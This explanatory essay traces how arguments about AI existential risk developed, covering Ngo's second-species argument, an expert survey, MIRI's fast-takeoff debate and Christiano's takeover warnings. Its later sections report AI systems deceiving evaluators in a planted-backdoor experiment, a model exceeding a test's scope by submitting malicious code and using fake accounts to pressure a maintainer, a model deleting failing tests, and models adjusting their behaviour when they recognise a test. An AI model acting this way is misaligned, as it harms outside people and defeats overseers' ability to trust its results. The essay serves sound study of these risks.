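In *AGI safety from first principles* (September 2020), Ngo tried to supply what the critics had found missing. He published it because he thought the early arguments fitted modern machine learning poorly and the recent ones were "scattered and brief". Adamczewski had made the second complaint the year before. Ngo knew Adamczewski's essay but may not have got the idea from it.

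The report is about 15,000 words long and defends what Ngo calls the second species argument. Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them cooperate in complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at these things and don't want to obey, humanity could become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of the argument's four premises all coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

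**Superintelligence.** Ngo's premise is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. He defines intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks, whether or not the system wants to do them. Developers can train a system on each task separately, or train it to acquire general skills that it can apply to new tasks with little practice. He thinks the second method is necessary for work such as running a company, because there is too little data to learn it by repetition. Once AIs reach human level, people can copy them, make them larger than any brain and improve their design directly. Ngo adds that the standard arguments ignore how much of their ability humans owe to learning from one another. Many AIs might become superintelligent together in the same way, so the premise doesn't depend on a single AI doing so alone, or on how quickly it happens.

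**Goals.** These AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own. Ngo doesn't think this follows from the mathematical theory of rational choice. Instead, he counts a system as more goal-directed the more it has six properties:

- awareness of itself
- the ability to plan
- a tendency to judge plans by their consequences
- sensitivity to consequences that are distant or far in the future
- internal coherence
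- flexibility

Ngo finds it hard to say whether ordinary training will produce these properties, but many of them may be necessary for intellectual work. A system might also learn a concept during short tasks and then pursue it over much longer periods, a possibility Garfinkel and his questioner disagreed about in the Facebook example. Ngo says nobody yet knows how to predict when this will happen. The answer depends on how developers train AI and has little to do with the speed of takeoff.

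One step in Ngo's argument is that the AIs will be misaligned, with goals that conflict with ours. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want, so one that tries but makes mistakes isn't misaligned. He expects alignment to be hard partly because human values are complex and good behaviour is hard to identify, so developers may reward the wrong things. Influence is useful for many tasks, so training may also reward AIs for seeking it. Developers will also struggle to create training examples that distinguish the goal they want from other goals that produce the same behaviour. Looking inside the system to check its goals could help, but he expects that to be difficult. These problems can arise without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, although slow progress would give developers more time to deal with them.

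**Control.** Misaligned AIs will take power from humans. Ngo describes two ways this could happen. A single AI might make technological breakthroughs and seize control, as in *Superintelligence*. Or many misaligned AIs might gradually gain influence, as Christiano had suggested. Whether either happens depends on how fast AI develops, how well people understand what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict the systems' use, and how well they cooperate politically and economically.

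Speed therefore enters the argument directly only in the last premise, as one factor among four. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 24 per cent chance that the first three premises are all true. If misaligned AIs would then take control three times out of four in a sudden takeoff, but only once in four in a gradual one, the overall risk is 18 per cent in the first case and 6 per cent in the second. Slow progress might also make misalignment less likely. But someone who stops believing in a sudden takeoff would still have a reason to worry, though a weaker one.

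### Where the three texts differ

All three writers found the older case incomplete. Adamczewski sorted the arguments and asked which rely on a discontinuity. Garfinkel tested whether the best-known argument establishes its conclusion, and Ngo built a new version that would suit machine learning.

Ngo later came to regard most of the six arguments on his 2019 list as parts of one argument, and his 2020 report shows how they might fit together. For example, the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal belongs to the premise about misalignment, and the worry that AIs could come to dominate the economy belongs to the premise about control. If he is right, the shift Adamczewski described was partly a change in which parts of the argument people emphasised. But the role of speed did change. The first argument on the 2019 list depends on very fast progress, while in the 2020 report speed only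 affects how likely a loss of control is.

Garfinkel and Ngo differ most over the question Adamczewski left open, why people wouldn't fix misaligned systems while they were still weak. Garfinkel thinks people probably would, because the faults would show early and spoil the product. Ngo's reasons for expecting misalignment suggest that a system could have the wrong goals and still behave well enough to sell.

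## What surveys, later arguments and AI systems show

### What researchers believed

Adamczewski had asked people who prioritise AI to say which argument persuaded them. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett took up a closely related question, surveying researchers in AI safety and governance to learn which existential risk scenarios experts now found most plausible. Of the 135 researchers they contacted, 75 (56 per cent) replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) refers readers to Adamczewski's, Garfinkel's and Ngo's work for background.

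Each respondent had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these had happened:

- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The survey labels this scenario "Superintelligence".
- Many AIs learn during training to seek influence, and humans lose control once those AIs are capable enough.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
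- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans, or make one much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The second and third come from the account Christiano published in March 2019, too late for Adamczewski's draft. The median probability for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three of the five a probability of 10 per cent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

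Adamczewski was therefore right that people with the same priority had quite different dangers in mind. The survey also supports his claim of a shift, because 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field. But Clarke and colleagues warn that some may have lowered it only because they came to think other catastrophes more likely to happen first. Suppose someone once put the risk from this scenario at 4 per cent and from all other AI catastrophes at 1 per cent. If they now put the others at 16 per cent, the scenario's share of the total has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent, even though they still put its risk at 4 per cent.

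The survey also did not cover people's reasons for working on AI. A researcher might think the "Superintelligence" scenario improbable but still work on it because it seems the most preventable.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers AI experts more generally. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps people who find them weak stop reading, which is the selection effect Trammell described. According to the paper, earlier surveys hadn't established which arguments experts find most plausible, so this information was still scarce six years after Adamczewski asked for it.

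### Whether anyone filled in the newer arguments

Adamczewski also complained that nobody had worked out the newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom's. Clarke and colleagues agreed in their 2021 survey report that this was still true. They wrote that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents thought it no more likely, and that most of the "other scenarios" respondents described had no public write-up.

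The argument about misuse has since become much more exact, partly because AI developers now have to decide what is safe to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of these models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had crossed only the lower threshold.

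Adamczewski had asked why misuse was an argument about AI in particular. The thresholds provide an answer, which is that AI may supply the expertise that malicious people lack. They don't address his other objection, that misuse is rarely an existential risk.

The argument about dictatorship has changed more. Tyrannies have often ended when the tyrant died, and advanced AI might remove this limit by extending life or letting people copy minds onto computers. In this argument, gradual progress can even make things worse. Nobody would have time to plan how to control AI for their own ends if it went from nearly useless to superintelligent within days, but a small group might if the change took a few years, and governments might still be too slow to stop them.

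By 2026 some longtermists had shifted their attention from human extinction to extreme concentration of power, partly for these reasons. They had also become more hopeful about alignment, because language models understand brief and vague requests better than many people had expected a decade earlier. The main objection to this shift is that the effects of human decisions tend to fade over centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. New technology has also often upset the balance of power, and it could bring down a dictatorship that AI had helped create.

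Some other causes of this shift don't bear on whether the argument is sound. Political events in the United States and the conduct of AI companies have made the danger from human ambition more vivid, and the issue attracts allies who find extinction hard to believe in. So Ngo's worry about people who change their reasons but keep their priorities also applies to this later shift.

### The older argument in 2025

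The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000, never gave up the older argument. In 2025 it published *The Problem*, a new introduction to that argument. *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will pursue goals persistently, and that developers using present methods will fail to give them the right goals. MIRI believes such a system would have both the reason and the ability to wipe out humanity. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively.

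It is unclear whether this version needs a discontinuity. MIRI expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. It also argues that many alignment problems don't appear in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". When the text appeared on LessWrong, one critic objected that it ignored the possibility that AIs of roughly human ability will exist for several years before much stronger ones do. The critic argued that during that period people could study these AIs for signs of misalignment, use them for safety research and take the danger more seriously. According to another comment, a three-year period of this kind would make a takeover about a third as likely. Someone who had helped edit the text replied that most of its points also hold if progress is slow, but was only 70 per cent confident and hadn't checked for this while editing.

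Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. In his analogy, a city is raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, whatever its keepers learned while it was small has to work the first time on the adult. Raising 100 dragons with different owners doesn't help, because at some point the dragons together will be able to destroy the city.

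Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that there is such a point but not that the lessons will probably fail. He noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to take over from the level at which they could succeed. If AIs reach the first level long before the second, researchers will be able to study AIs that are plotting but too weak to succeed, and test remedies on them. If the order is reversed, researchers will have very capable AIs without hostile aims to help with alignment. Researchers will miss out on both benefits only if AIs reach the two levels at about the same time, and Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect this unless progress is extremely fast.

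Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, but the last six surprise them, and a third of the researchers' solutions fail. He thought this would be enough to kill everyone. Another participant replied that safeguards can back each other up, so two-thirds of them working might be plenty.

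If three safeguards each have a one in three chance of failing independently, the chance of disaster is about 70 per cent when all three have to work and about 4 per cent when any one of them is enough. But if a single surprise would defeat all three together, the backups add nothing and the chance is 33 per cent. None of these figures depends on how fast AI improves, so this part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone expected gradual progress.

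The argument continued after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objected that the book spends only two sentences of its introduction on fast takeoff, even though its claim that humanity gets a single attempt depends on a fast takeoff. She reports that Yudkowsky denied this. In a comment on *contra collier on iabied*, a reply to the review, she withdrew her wording about a runaway intelligence explosion but still held that the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

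*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects similar complaints from other reviewers. ("FOOM" is a nickname for a runaway intelligence explosion.) The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book left out the crucial period between human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In his view, the right question is whether people can align one generation of AI and then use it to help align the next, and so on. One reader answered with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where a gradual drop in temperature left rubber seals too cold before launch and led to the sudden loss of the whole vehicle.

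*Challenger* shows that MIRI's argument depends on there being a point beyond which mistakes are fatal and the lessons learned earlier no longer work. AI could reach that point through smooth progress. But MIRI's near-certainty is harder to defend if progress is slow, because people would have more chances to discover which lessons fail.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Christiano, whom Adamczewski credited with much of the gradual argument, now warns of a much faster takeover. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to the journalist Paul Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like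 a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

Christiano gave more figures in an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of a takeover in the same period closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went at full speed and took no precautions that would slow them much.

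This sounds like Bostrom's argument, but it doesn't require a discontinuity. Christiano refers to "AI systems" in the plural, and he had long expected hyperbolic growth without a jump. On such a curve, change can be manageable one year and unmanageable the next. The gradual and fast arguments can therefore describe different parts of the same curve.

Christiano also answers the question Adamczewski left open: why people wouldn't fix misaligned systems in time. He thinks AI companies are too poorly protected against theft to slow down safely. If one held back a powerful system to make it safe, someone might steal the system or the methods for building it. He also doubts that the people responsible for assessing the risks would notice problems soon enough. Weak security makes it harder for one company to keep a decisive lead, which counts against the older argument, but it also puts any company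 that pauses to fix its systems at a disadvantage.

These are one expert's estimates, and his audience had no record of similar events against which to check them.

### How gradual progress has been

AI has mostly improved gradually at particular tasks, though the pace has varied widely. MIRI cites Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. A participant in the LessWrong discussion who was sympathetic to MIRI gave a longer history, in which Go programs could play to some standard by 2009 and were far beyond any human about eight years later. In chess, the same change took around 40 years from the mid-1960s.

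The same participant explained how smooth progress can still feel sudden to users. Suppose a job requires recognising dogs in photographs with an error rate below 10 per cent, and skilled people err 5 per cent of the time. While the best program has an error rate of 15 per cent, the employer has to hire people. Once a program reaches 9 per cent, the employer may replace nearly all of them, because software is faster and cheaper and never gets tired. AI's share of the work could therefore jump from none to almost all, even though the error rate fell steadily.

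General ability has also risen more steadily than Yudkowsky once expected. Collier recalls that he predicted AI would move almost immediately from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein. She writes that AI has instead spent plenty of time in between, and that models have improved fairly predictably as developers made them larger.

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could end this pattern. In early September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers, and was speeding up its research in line with existing trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI. Outside testing was consistent with both assessments.

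A doubling in pace would not itself be a discontinuity. If AI research went at its normal pace for a year, twice as fast the next year and four times as fast the year after, researchers would make seven years of progress in three, but with many intermediate systems along the way. In a discontinuity, that progress would arrive in one step.

Anthropic's figures describe work inside one company, so they can't show how far ahead of its rivals any developer is. A decisive strategic advantage depends on that lead. Smooth progress so far also can't rule out a later jump. One contributor to the debate about Yudkowsky and Soares's book imagined developers giving an existing language model long-term memory and letting it run continuously. The model could start working tirelessly towards a goal, even though it might not become any smarter overnight.

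### Deception by weaker systems

Adamczewski's reasoning about the treacherous turn implies that AI systems will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it, and that their makers will probably learn from the attempts. People can now check this prediction.

The first half of this prediction has held up well. MIRI describes a January 2024 experiment, "Sleeper Agents", in which Anthropic researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training. The AI kept them secret in later evaluations and tried, incompetently, to calculate when to lie to its evaluators so that they would release it. Because the researchers had planted the instructions, the experiment couldn't show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. MIRI also draws a different lesson from early incompetence than Adamczewski did. It says some observers see a clumsy attempt and conclude too soon that this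 kind of behaviour is harmless.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally available models were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

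UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano used this case in Toronto to illustrate how a model can treat humans as obstacles to its assigned task.

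Here a model attempted deception and failed, and people found out, much as Adamczewski expected. But this differs from a treacherous turn because Mythos 5 was trying to complete the task AISI had given it, and the person it tried to deceive was an outsider, not its developer. The result also comes from one kind of test with the usual safeguards off, so the figure of 9 in 43 doesn't measure how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

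The model might also have believed that nobody real was involved. To investigate this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed it in simulated copies of the original test and asked it directly about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could therefore get a false explanation of the model's behaviour.

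### Whether detection led to repair

The incident led AISI to tighten the security and monitoring of its tests and to stop enabling internet access by default. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing. It still released Fable 5.1 and, three weeks later, Opus 5.5. This fits Shah's 2019 warning that people might keep using AI that was "aligned enough".

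There is some evidence that developers can reduce a fault once they know about it. In the 2025 discussion of MIRI's text, Yudkowsky complained that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code. A participant replied that such cheating had become less common as developers' methods improved, even though the models had become more capable, and cited Anthropic's measurements for its Claude 4 models. Christiano expects such repairs to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

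It is harder to tell whether anyone has fixed the behaviour behind the July incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models detecting that they are being tested. If the models are detecting the tests, the developer would see better results without having fixed the behaviour.

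Anthropic's measurements suggest that this problem is growing. During audits, the company examines a model's internal activity and scores how far the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect an important choice. As cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures reveal a weakness in Adamczewski's reasoning, because the ability to recognise a test can also improve gradually, and as it does, good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The figures don't show that the model hides bad intentions, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness makes the model's behaviour better or worse.
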